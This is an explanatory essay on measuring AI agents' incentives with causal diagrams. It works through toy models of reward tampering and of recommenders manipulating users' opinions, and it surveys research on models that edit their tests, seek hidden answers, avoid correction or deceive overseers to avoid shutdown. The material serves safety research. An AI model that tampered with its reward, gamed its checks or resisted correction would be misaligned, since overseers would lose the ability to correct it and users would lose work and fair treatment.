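- **Add an assumption and state it.** An engineer who built the coin-tossing machine may know that the decision isn't connected to it. For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues' estimates of users' preferences rest on assumptions about how opinions change.
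- **Measure something else.** Carey suggests looking for definitions that are easier to test. One option is to replace X with a fresh random draw from its distribution under the reference decision. The mediation formula then gives the right answer even with a variable like W, as long as the analyst has measured c. In the coin example this loss is 0.5 in both models. It has a different meaning, however, because a fresh draw also destroys the match between X and W in the model where the decision has no effect on either.

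Asking the agent is unlikely to help. Carey discusses a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned something about what causes what. But the theorem covers only the effects of interventions, not counterfactuals such as how the same coin would have landed after another decision. An agent can do well without knowing that, because nothing it experiences depends on the answer.

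A simulator hides the problem because its code always implements one particular model. A programmer who needs a coin that is fair after either decision could write either of the two models without noticing the difference. Both programs would match all the real data, but one would give a fixed-policy loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. Judging a simulated loss therefore requires knowing why the programmer chose those functions and whether others that fit the data equally well would change the result.

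## Worked example: an agent that can tamper with its reward

An agent tampers with its reward when it improperly influences the process that produces the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to show when an agent could gain by tampering. Adding numbers to a small version of the paper's diagram shows how much the agent could gain and how much the measures differ.

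### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function turns each state into a number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add a node at each step for the reward function then in force. That function depends on the previous function, the state, the agent's last action, and what the user really wants, since users may also correct it. The first action can then raise the next reward by two routes:

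- action → state → reward, where the agent changes the world
- action → reward function → reward, where the agent changes how the system scores the world.

The designers want the agent to use only the upper route.

The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, and the user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that reverse the reward for rocks or for diamonds. An agent that maximises its recorded reward will make both rewards positive and then push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

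An agent can also leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. The diagram for this problem has a node for the relationship between the world and the information the reward function receives, and the unwanted path to reward runs through that node.

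Both kinds of tampering differ from exploiting a badly written reward function. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) mentions an agent that is meant to stack blocks but is rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face. It can earn the reward by flipping the block over. The reward function and its inputs still work as designed, so a diagram of reward tampering would not reveal the problem.

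### A model with one choice

Suppose an agent has one day and can either work or tamper. All the numbers here are invented.

| Variable | How it gets its value |
|---|---|
| Action | The agent chooses "work" or "tamper" |
| Task | Finished with probability 0.8 if the agent works, otherwise unfinished |
| Reward function | Altered with probability p if the agent tampers, otherwise original |
| Recorded reward (the utility) | 1 if the task is finished or the function is altered, otherwise 0 |

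The random inputs to the task and to the reward function are independent. The reward function lies on a path from the action to the reward, so it passes both graphical tests whatever p is. The calculation below uses "work" as the reference decision.

1. **V\*.** Working earns 0.8 on average and tampering earns p, so V* is the larger of the two. The agent works if p is below 0.8 and tampers if p is above it.
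2. **Value of control.** An agent that chose the rule for the reward function could have it altered every time and always earn 1. The value of control is 1 − V*.
3. **The reference response.** When the agent works, the function always stays original.
4. **Fixed-policy loss.** Hold the function at "original" and keep the agent's policy. An agent that was working still earns 0.8 and loses nothing. An agent that was tampering now earns 0, because it has done no work, and loses p.
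5. **Re-optimised loss.** Hold the function at "original" and let the agent adapt. It works and earns 0.8, so the loss is V* − 0.8.

| p | V* | Value of control | Fixed-policy loss | Re-optimised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 or 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

At p = 0.8 the two actions tie, hence the two figures for the fixed-policy loss.

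The value of control stays at 0.2 until p reaches 0.8, then falls to 0 as the agent gets better at tampering, because an agent that can already alter the function reliably gains little from a wizard. An analyst who reported only this measure would record the fall from 0.2 to 0.05 as an improvement, even though the agent at 0.2 works and the agent at 0.05 tampers. The re-optimised loss and the value of control add up to 0.2 in this model, so the loss rises by as much as the value of control falls.

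The two losses also differ in their sensitivity to errors in p. If p rises from 0.79 to 0.81, the fixed-policy loss jumps from 0 to 0.81, but the re-optimised loss rises only to 0.01. The jump reflects a change in what the agent does and should not be read as a jump in what it gains. A team that knows only that p lies between 0.75 and 0.9 should therefore report a re-optimised loss between 0 and 0.1, and say that it cannot tell whether the agent will tamper.

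Neither loss measures the harm to the user. At p = 0.95 the agent gains 0.15 by tampering, while the chance that the user's task gets finished falls from 80% to zero.

The value of do equals the value of control in this model, because forcing the function to be altered gives the agent a reward of 1 whatever it does. Shachter and Heckerman's condition fails here because the action also affects reward through the task, but the two values are still equal, as in the income tax example.

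### An incentive without tampering

At p = 0.5 the agent works and both losses are 0, but the reward function still has an instrumental control incentive. If the agent kept working but the function responded as if the agent had tampered, the function would be altered half the time, and the agent would be rewarded on half of the days when its work fails. Expected reward would rise by 0.1, to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and this change in expected utility means the incentive is formally present.

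To tamper, the agent would have to give up the day's work, which is worth more, so it doesn't. The 0.1 is what it would gain if tampering took none of its time, for example because it could start a second copy of itself to do the tampering. A designer planning to give the agent that ability should recalculate the losses with that option included.

Carey's definitions of intent distinguish the two cases. In both the additive and the subtractive sense, the agent intends to influence only the task at p = 0.5 and only the reward function at p = 0.95. The instrumental control incentive is present in both cases, so a designer who knew only whether it was present could not tell which agent tampers.

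### More than one day

The single-day example leaves out one of the main reasons to tamper, which is that an altered function may keep producing reward on later days. Suppose p is 0.5, the agent has five days, and it earns 1 on the day it alters the function and on every day after that. Working every day earns 5 × 0.8 = 4. An agent that tampers on the first day, and works on the other four if the attempt fails, earns an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 4.1. Tampering is now the better choice, even though p hasn't changed.

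Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram with one decision can represent a case like this if the decision is the choice of a whole policy. With "work every day" as the reference, the re-optimised loss for the reward function is 0.1 over five days. Over ten days, the agent's best policy is to keep trying to tamper until it succeeds or only four days remain. It then earns about 9 instead of 8, so the loss is about 1.

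*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable agent trained to maximise all its future reward could collect the maximum at every step after tampering, whether or not it could do what people asked. It would then also gain by stopping people from switching it off or undoing the change, and by deceiving them beforehand. In the five-day model, restoring the original function every night would again remove the agent's gain from tampering, because each attempt could raise only one day's reward. But the agent would then gain from any way of preventing the restoration that sacrificed little reward, so we would also have to measure the value of controlling the restoration mechanism.

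### The penalty that deters tampering

In the one-day model, the re-optimised loss is also the smallest penalty that removes the agent's reason to tamper. At p = 0.95, tampering with a penalty c leaves the agent with 0.95 − c, compared with 0.8 for working. The agent is indifferent at c = 0.15 and does better by working if the penalty is any larger. The fixed-policy loss of 0.95 is more than six times the penalty needed.

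This calculation assumes that the agent is always penalized for tampering. If monitors catch one attempt in ten, the penalty has to exceed 1.5. It must be larger still if it is applied through the reward function the agent is trying to alter. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that an agent cannot be punished through the original function once a new one has replaced it. If the penalty applies only when tampering fails, which happens 5% of the time, it must exceed 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.

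The penalty can also exceed the re-optimised loss if the tampering action has some other benefit. Suppose the tampering action also finishes the task 85% of the time. An agent that couldn't affect its reward function would still take that action, for an expected reward of 0.85. At p = 0.95, V* is 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.9925, so the re-optimised loss is 0.1425. But deterring the action requires a penalty above 0.1925, because the agent's alternative is ordinary work, worth 0.8. In general, the re-optimised loss is a lower bound on the penalty, provided that every permitted action leaves the function as it would be under the reference decision.

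### Judging outcomes by the current reward function

Designers can try to make tampering worthless to the agent instead of making the agent give up more to do it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this idea current-reward-function optimisation and credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early version. The agent predicts the future states that would follow from each plan and scores all of them with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

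In the one-day model, the agent's utility becomes 1 if the task is finished and 0 if not. Tampering earns 0, so the agent works on the task whatever the value of p. At p = 0.95, the figures change as follows.

| Measure | Agent maximises recorded reward | Agent uses its current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| V* | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Value of control | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fixed-policy loss | 0.95 | 0 |
| Re-optimised loss | 0.15 | 0 |

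The formal incentive at p = 0.5 also disappears. All these values are zero because the graph no longer has a path from the later reward function to the agent's utility.

The result is less secure when the agent acts more than once. Tomorrow's reward function will guide tomorrow's actions, which matter to the agent's present goals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot gathers 10 stones a day and its current function wrongly rewards rocks. If it passes its owner today, the owner will correct the function, and tomorrow the robot will gather only diamonds. Avoiding the owner means gathering one fewer rock today.

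The robot's current reward function assigns 10 + 0 = 10 to passing the owner and 9 + 10 = 19 to avoiding the owner, so the robot avoids correction. The re-optimised loss for tomorrow's function is 19 − 10 = 9 when passing the owner is the reference decision. The robot has a strong reason to keep the wrong reward function, though it has no reason to give itself an easier one.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe a variant that ignores this effect. The robot plans as though it will still be gathering rocks tomorrow, whatever happens to its function. Passing the owner then looks worth 20 and avoiding the owner 19, so the robot walks past and gets corrected. Within this plan, the loss for tomorrow's function is 0. But the robot also won't protect its function from accidents, and it may spend one day moving rocks into the goal area and the next day removing them. The better choice depends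 on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes or about resistance to deliberate ones.

Both variants rely on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions. If other people or agents could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score only states of the world, not the later reward function. For the variant that considers its future behaviour, the agent must not be able to learn anything useful about how the world works from changes to the function.

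Even when these assumptions hold, the remedy does not protect the reward function's inputs. Suppose that tampering forges a sensor reading with probability 0.95 and leaves the function unchanged. The figures are then the same as the original ones, including the re-optimised loss of 0.15, because the current function would give the forged reading the highest reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on raw observations, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Neither approach helps if the function was wrong to begin with and nobody corrects it.

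Another of the paper's designs scores the agent by the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. With that policy as the reference, the agent maximises the same quantity that the re-optimised loss subtracts from V*. At p = 0.95 it works and earns 0.8, so the 0.15 loss is also the recorded reward that the designers forgo by choosing this design. The agent can plan for corrections before they arrive, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. It may also still gain by extracting information about what the user wants, perhaps forcefully.

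Opryshko and colleagues turned current-reward-function optimisation into a training method. When a new experience has a surprising reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. They tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that changed the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards, while the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

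The method needs some initial data without tampering, so that the agent starts with a reasonable idea of the task. It also needs accurate estimates. If their error never exceeds ε, the method is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. Learning to tamper in the one-day model lowers true performance by 0.8, so the guarantee would apply if the error stayed below 0.4. With an error just under 0.4, it would not cover a subtler form of tampering that lowered true performance by only 0.1.

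### Do trained models pursue recorded reward?

All the positive losses above are for an agent that maximises recorded reward. A trained model's goal might instead be to finish the task, in which case the last column of the table gives the right utility and the losses are zero. The two kinds of model behave alike whenever the reward matches the task, so ordinary performance doesn't distinguish them.

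Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one behaviour and another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

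The researchers avoided simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt because a capable model might realise it was being tested. They included an opposing party because, in early trials, models told about only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more, on average across 14 tests. Conflicts between the other parties changed behaviour by a roughly constant amount. In a test with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

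| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method also detected models that others had trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit the unit tests used to grade it. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

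These results are good evidence that recorded reward belongs in the utility node for the late o3 checkpoint, at least on tasks like these. They come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. A negative result for another model would be harder to interpret, because the documents might not have changed its beliefs.

But the 78 points measure how often behaviour changes, not how large the incentive is. In the one-day model, raising p from 0.5 to either 0.81 or 0.95 changes the rate of tampering from 0% to 100%, although the gain from tampering is 0.01 at 0.81 and 0.15 at 0.95. The experiment also tested whether the models would follow the grader, but didn't let them alter it. Following the grader is a reason to expect tampering only if the models also have the opportunity and ability to tamper.

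### Do agents tamper as much as they gain by it?

Experiments in which agents can tamper show that behaviour can differ from the calculated incentive in either direction. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied reinforcement learning agents with a bounded reward for keeping an internal quantity near a set level. When tampering was possible, all 80 trained agents tampered. In one condition, only 1 of 20 agents solved the task, compared with all 20 when tampering was switched off. Yet in the cases where the study calculated the best policy, that policy tampered only once or twice and still reached the goal. The trained agents' failure to solve the task therefore came partly from imperfect learning, and inferring the incentive from their behaviour would overestimate it.

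A model may look for a shortcut even when it has nothing to gain. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, by searching the project's history for the official fix, inspecting its stored data, or looking through the file system for hidden tests. Searching for an answer isn't strictly reward tampering, but it poses the same problem for measurement, because the models tried even though the true gain was zero. Gui attributes the attempts to a habit that models acquired in training environments where answers did leak.

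The attempts were mostly on the hardest problems, as the one-day model would predict for an agent that believed the search might work. If tampering succeeds half the time, the agent prefers to work on a problem it can solve with probability 0.8 and to tamper on one it can solve with probability 0.3. The pattern is therefore some evidence of how the models respond to difficulty, but not of how much they could gain by tampering.

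Rare tampering is equally weak evidence that the incentive is small. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), discusses a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of runs, and further training against exploitation didn't eliminate it. The review considers the finding striking but questions whether models would learn the behaviour under more natural conditions. The models had the same opportunity in the other runs, so the low rate shows that they seldom took it but doesn't show how much they would have gained.

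Safe behaviour may also be accidental. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of standard safety gridworlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In a test of whether agents allow people to interrupt them, models scored well on the hidden measure because they had misunderstood the environment. Elsewhere, reinforcement learning failed to correct bad behaviour because models settled on a rewarding strategy before trying the safe one. In both cases, the models' behaviour depended on what they had understood or tried, as well as on which strategy earned the most reward.

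Experimenters could learn more about the size of the incentive by varying the penalty for tampering. In the one-day model at p = 0.95, an optimal agent would tamper under a penalty of 0.14 and work under a penalty of 0.16, which would show that the re-optimised loss is about 0.15. In a trained model, the penalty at which behaviour changes would reflect the model's mistakes and habits as well as its real opportunities. A model like those in Gui's study might keep searching under a small penalty even though its calculated loss was zero. Designers who want to stop the behaviour would then need a larger penalty than they calculated, or have to train the habit away.

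## Worked example: a recommender that can change its users' opinions

In the one-day model of reward tampering, the agent had to stop working to tamper. A recommender does not have to make this trade-off, because the same post can get a click and change the user's mind. The unwanted influence is therefore mixed with the wanted kind, and it can affect many people even when it is worth very little to the recommender. The small model below uses invented numbers to show how the measures behave in this case.

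### One post, one user

| Variable | How it gets its value |
|---|---|
| Original opinion | Left or right, with equal probability |
| Estimate | Matches the original opinion 80% of the time |
| Post | The recommender sees the estimate and picks an ordinary left post, an ordinary right post or an emotive left post |
| Final opinion | Same as the original, except that an emotive left post turns a right-leaning user left with probability 0.5 |
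| Clicks (utility) | 1 if the post and the final opinion are on the same side, otherwise 0 |
| Lost custom (utility) | −0.2 if the final opinion differs from the original, otherwise 0 |

The 0.2 deduction is for lost business, since some users later resent having been influenced and use the service less. A click from a user whose opinion has changed is therefore worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Suppose the estimate is "left". Of these users, 80% really do lean left, so an ordinary left post earns 0.8. An emotive left post earns the same from them and also converts half of the rest:

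0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.88.

If the estimate is "right", an ordinary right post earns 0.8. An emotive left post earns only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.52. The best policy is to show the emotive post when the estimate is "left" and the ordinary right post otherwise, and the two estimates are equally common, so

V* = (0.88 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.84.

Half of all users see the emotive post. It changes the opinion of one in ten of them, or 5% of all users.

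### What more control would be worth

| Variable | Value of do | Value of control |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Estimate | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Final opinion | 0.06 | 0.12 |

**Original opinion.** If every user started out on the left, ordinary left posts would always get a click, giving a utility of 1. The original opinion has no causes, so the two measures give the same value.

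**Estimate.** An estimate that always reads "left" carries no information. The recommender's best response is to show everyone the emotive post, which gives a utility of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 and changes the opinions of a quarter of all users. A perfect estimate would raise utility to 1 and change nobody's opinion, since the recommender would never show a left post to a right-leaning user. The value of control over the estimate is as high as any in the table, even though using that control to make the estimate perfect would end the manipulation.

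Forcing every user's final opinion to the left guarantees a click on every left post, but it changes half of the users' opinions, which reduces utility by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, to 0.90. A soft intervention can do better because its rule may use both causes of the final opinion, the original opinion and the post. The best rule makes users adopt whichever side the recommender posts. The recommender then posts the side that the estimate indicates, gets a click every time, and incurs the 0.2 penalty for a changed opinion only in the 20% of cases where the estimate was wrong. Utility is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

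The rule for final opinion has no direct access to the estimate but gets the information through the post, which is why the gain doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. No other rule does better, because the post and the original opinion must differ at least 20% of the time under any policy. When they differ, the outcome is worth 0.8 if the user's final opinion matches the post and 0 otherwise.

### What its present influence is worth

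Under the graphical test, final opinion is the only variable, apart from the two utilities, that can have an instrumental control incentive. To measure the incentive, we use an ordinary post as the reference decision. The post can be on either side, because neither ordinary post changes anyone's opinion.

When the estimate is "left", the recommender shows the emotive post, which earns 0.88 in expectation. The post would earn 0.80 if opinions responded as they would to an ordinary post, so the fixed-policy loss is 0.08. When the estimate is "right", the recommender shows an ordinary post, so the loss is zero. The average loss is 0.04, which equals the 5% of users who change multiplied by the 0.8 that each is worth.

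The re-optimised loss is also 0.04. Once opinions can't change, either left post is the best response to a "left" estimate, so the recommender can't improve on the emotive one it was already using.

Estimating the 0.04 from real data would require users' original opinions, which the recommender's own logs don't contain. The mediation formula needs them because they affect both final opinions and utility. Suppose the analyst knows only each user's estimate, post, final opinion and utility. Among users with a "left" estimate who saw the emotive post, those who ended up on the left had an average utility of (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.9 ≈ 0.978, because some had been converted from the right and had a utility of only 0.8. Those who ended up on the right had a utility of 0. After an ordinary post, 80% of users with this estimate would be on the left, so the formula gives an average utility of 0.8 ×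 0.978 ≈ 0.782 instead of the true 0.80. The estimated loss is therefore 0.098 instead of 0.08 for these users, and 0.049 instead of 0.04 on average over all users. Surveying users before they see any posts would fix this.

The result also depends on how persuasive the emotive post is, which is probably the number a real team would know least about.

| Chance of turning a right-leaning user | V* | Value of control | Fixed-policy loss | Re-optimised loss | Users whose opinion changes |
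|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.872 | 0.088 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 50% |

When the chance is just below 0.94, the recommender shows ordinary posts to users it predicts lean right, but above 0.94 it does better by showing everyone the emotive post. From the second row to the third, the share of users whose opinion changes rises from 9% to 50%, while the re-optimised loss rises by less than 0.03. The recommender's gain is a poor measure of how many people are affected, so a team that is unsure whether the chance is 0.9 or 1 should report both columns.

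### A reference decision that misleads

Now take the emotive left post as the reference instead, and look at users whose estimate is "right". The recommender shows them an ordinary right post and changes no opinions. But the loss compares this with a world in which their opinions respond as if they had seen the emotive post. In that world, half of the 80% who lean right have turned left. Only 40% still click on the right post, and the 40% who changed cost 0.2 each:

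0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The fixed-policy loss is 0.80 − 0.32 = 0.48, six times the figure for the users whom the recommender actually manipulates. But this loss measures how much the recommender gains by not sending an emotive left post to people who probably lean right, which is not the concern. If the recommender could adapt, it would show these users left posts and get 0.52, so the re-optimised loss is 0.28, which is smaller but equally irrelevant.

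For users whose estimate is "left", the emotive reference gives a loss of 0, because the recommender shows them emotive posts anyway. The figures are therefore the wrong way round, since the loss is 0 for users who are manipulated and large for those who are not. A team could easily make this mistake by using its present system's behaviour as the reference. If that system already shows everyone emotive posts, comparing it with itself will make its influence look harmless.

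### Rewarding only the clicks that unchanged users would give

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) observes that some parts of the world are hard to write a reward for. For example, designers would not want to list which political opinions a recommender should encourage. The paper calls such a variable "delicate" if it is also easy to harm by deliberate action. It proposes that designers pick a default action, work out how the delicate variable would have developed after it, and score every real action as though the variable had developed that way, so that an action's effects through the delicate variable do not change its score.

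The recommender's default is an ordinary post, and its objective is to maximise E_π[U_{F_r}], where F_r is the final opinion after that default. The re-optimised loss subtracts this same quantity from V*. The objective rewards the recommender for the clicks a user would have given with their opinion unchanged.

| Objective, when the estimate is "left" | Ordinary left post | Emotive left post | Ordinary right post |
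|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and custom as they occur | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Path-specific objective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 1 for each changed opinion | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Under the path-specific objective, both losses are 0 because the recommender no longer gets any reward through final opinion. But the two left posts now tie, so an optimal recommender may show either. If it shows the emotive one, 5% of users still change their minds. The effect on users may therefore be the same as before, even though the loss fell from 0.04 to 0.

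The tie is also easily broken. Suppose emotive posts come with better photographs, which earn an extra 0.02 clicks whatever the user's opinion. The emotive post then scores higher under the path-specific objective, 0.82 to 0.80, so the recommender will always show it and change those 5% of opinions. The change is a side effect that the recommender has no incentive to cause. Carey's impact incentive would detect it, but neither loss does.

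Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already maintain them under pressure from many directions. But they also note that the content a user finds most interesting might be the content that radicalises them. Stability is hard to prove, though a counterexample can disprove it.

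In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. If plans are instead scored as though the person stays on the path, the short way appears worthless and the agent takes the long way. The re-optimised loss for the person's position is therefore 9. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage. The same flexibility would be useful in a recommender, since people change their minds for many reasons and should then see posts that suit them.

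The second test used a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who got good recommendations came back more often, which the designers were happy to encourage, and users also grew more interested in whatever topics they saw, which was the delicate part. The simulation ran a population of recommenders and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. The path-specific versions changed only the score that decided which were best. There were three ways of filling in the users' undisturbed preferences:

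- simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy, here random recommendations;
- assume a rule for how preferences drift by themselves;
- freeze preferences at their starting values.

All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, had little effect on accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The trusted-policy version did slightly better. None stopped the drift. People in this simulation always grow to like what they are shown, so even entirely random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender shows each person the same topics repeatedly.

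A bad default damages training as well as measurement. Suppose the designers chose the emotive left post as the default. For users with a "right" estimate, left posts would then score 0.52 under the objective and the ordinary right post would score 0.32. The recommender would learn to show left posts to everyone, as if the emotive post had already changed their opinions. If it showed ordinary left posts, which tie with emotive ones, its real utility would be 0.5.

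### Predicted clicks as a substitute

Everitt and colleagues suggest a simpler way to build the same kind of objective, which is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender then gains no reward by changing the user, because the predictions don't change with them. They require the model to predict what the *original* user would click on, without the effect of posts the user has read since. They say one way to do this is to train the model on how many clicks each post gets when offered individually.

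That would remove the effect of earlier posts on later clicks, but it wouldn't help in the worked model, where a single post changes the user's mind before they decide whether to click. Among users with a "left" estimate, 90% click on the emotive post and 80% on the ordinary one, so a predictor trained on those records would predict 0.9 and 0.8. The recommender would again choose the emotive post, and by a wider margin (0.10 instead of 0.08), because predicted clicks leave out the lost business. The designers would have to measure users' opinions before the post and train the predictor on those.

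### Penalising the change

The other obvious remedy is an impact measure, here a penalty for moving users' opinions away from a safe baseline. In the worked model, showing an emotive post to a user with a "left" estimate changes that user's opinion with probability 0.1 and gains the recommender 0.08 more than showing an ordinary post. A penalty above 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8 per changed opinion therefore deters the recommender from showing the emotive post. At a penalty of 1, the emotive post is worth 0.78 and the ordinary one 0.80. Because the two aren't tied, the recommender won't choose the emotive post and change opinions as a side effect.

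Like the penalty for the café's takings, this penalty gives the recommender a new reason to control what it affects. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that it might try to stop users from developing new interests. Suppose the baseline is the user's original opinion, one user in ten would change their mind this week after talking to friends, and a dull post would prevent that conversation. At a penalty of 1, preventing it reduces the expected penalty by 0.1 per user, and that reduction alone is more than the recommender could have gained from emotive posts.

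A better baseline is the opinion the user would have held after an ordinary post. This helps a bit, because the recommender is not penalized for changes of mind that would have happened anyway. But it is still penalized whenever one of its own posts introduces a user to something they turn out to like. The cited post summarizes the contrast as "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence".

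If the designers add the penalty to the path-specific objective, any value above zero breaks the tie in favour of the ordinary post. They could use 0.01 instead of 0.8, and the recommender would have correspondingly little reason to keep anyone's opinions from changing. With the better photographs, the penalty would have to exceed 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. Ward and colleagues warn that the combination brings back some of the bad incentives, and in this model it does, but at a quarter of the strength or less. They also note that path-specific objectives alone do not address echo chambers, which can form without any intention to create them.

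### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

All of this assumes that someone knows how users' opinions respond to posts. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to learn this from the kind of records a recommender already keeps of what each user saw and chose.

A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences. Because nobody can check that estimate directly, an assumed formula turns the preferences into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until these match the recorded ones. The network can then be used to simulate a user's future under a recommender that doesn't exist yet, one step at a time, by adding each simulated choice to the user's history before predicting the next.

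To judge the resulting shifts, Carroll and colleagues compared them with two "safe" alternatives: the user's initial preferences, and "natural preference shifts", meaning how the user's preferences would have changed with a recommender that picks at random. They then took the items the user actually chose under the new recommender and asked how engaging those items would have been to the same user with the safe preferences.

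They tested this on simulated users, because true preferences can be looked up only in a simulation. The dataset had 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected to be easy to satisfy. In some regions of preference space their choices were more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The table gives total engagement for a myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, and for a long-term one trained by reinforcement learning. The "penalised" versions gave equal weight to engagement and the two safe scores. The last row is the first minus the third.

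| | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same items, initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same items, natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Engagement that depends on the shift | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

The last row is similar to the fixed-policy loss, with the random recommender as the reference. It differs because it uses the items users picked after their preferences had shifted, and users with their natural preferences might have picked others. It is still the closest published equivalent for a recommender. The long-term recommender gets the most engagement, but users with their natural preferences would have disliked the items they ended up with. The myopic recommender also shifts preferences, though less, so training a recommender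 to ignore the future doesn't fully prevent the problem.

The penalty lowers the long-term recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty as reducing engagement slightly, but a drop of this size would matter to a company.

Those figures come from recommenders trained and scored with full access to the simulated users. When only the learned model was available, its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but got the amounts wrong. For a long-term recommender trained inside the learned model without a penalty, the engagement that depended on the shift was 8.23, but the learned model estimated 5.01, about 40% too low. For the penalised version, the true figure was 1.05 and the estimate was 1.37, about 30% too high. The estimates would be good enough for choosing between the two, but anyone deciding whether the worse one is acceptable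 would be relying on a figure that understates the problem.

Other reasons for caution are that Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from shifting preferences, and that real users' preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what is in the feed. The method also requires the formula that turns preferences into choices. They found that a wrong formula made predictions of choices worse, which a team could check on real data, and that moderate errors in the formula did limited harm.

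Data is less of an obstacle than it was. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts likes, shares, favourites, dislikes and comments. The developers built it from the logs of 2.5 million users and 636 million engagement events, which they filtered down to 435,000 samples with histories of 150 steps. The simulator is a much larger version of the part of the method that predicts behaviour, but it doesn't predict opinions. Estimating how far a recommender shifts users' opinions would still require an assumption about how those opinions relate to the reactions it predicts.

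### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

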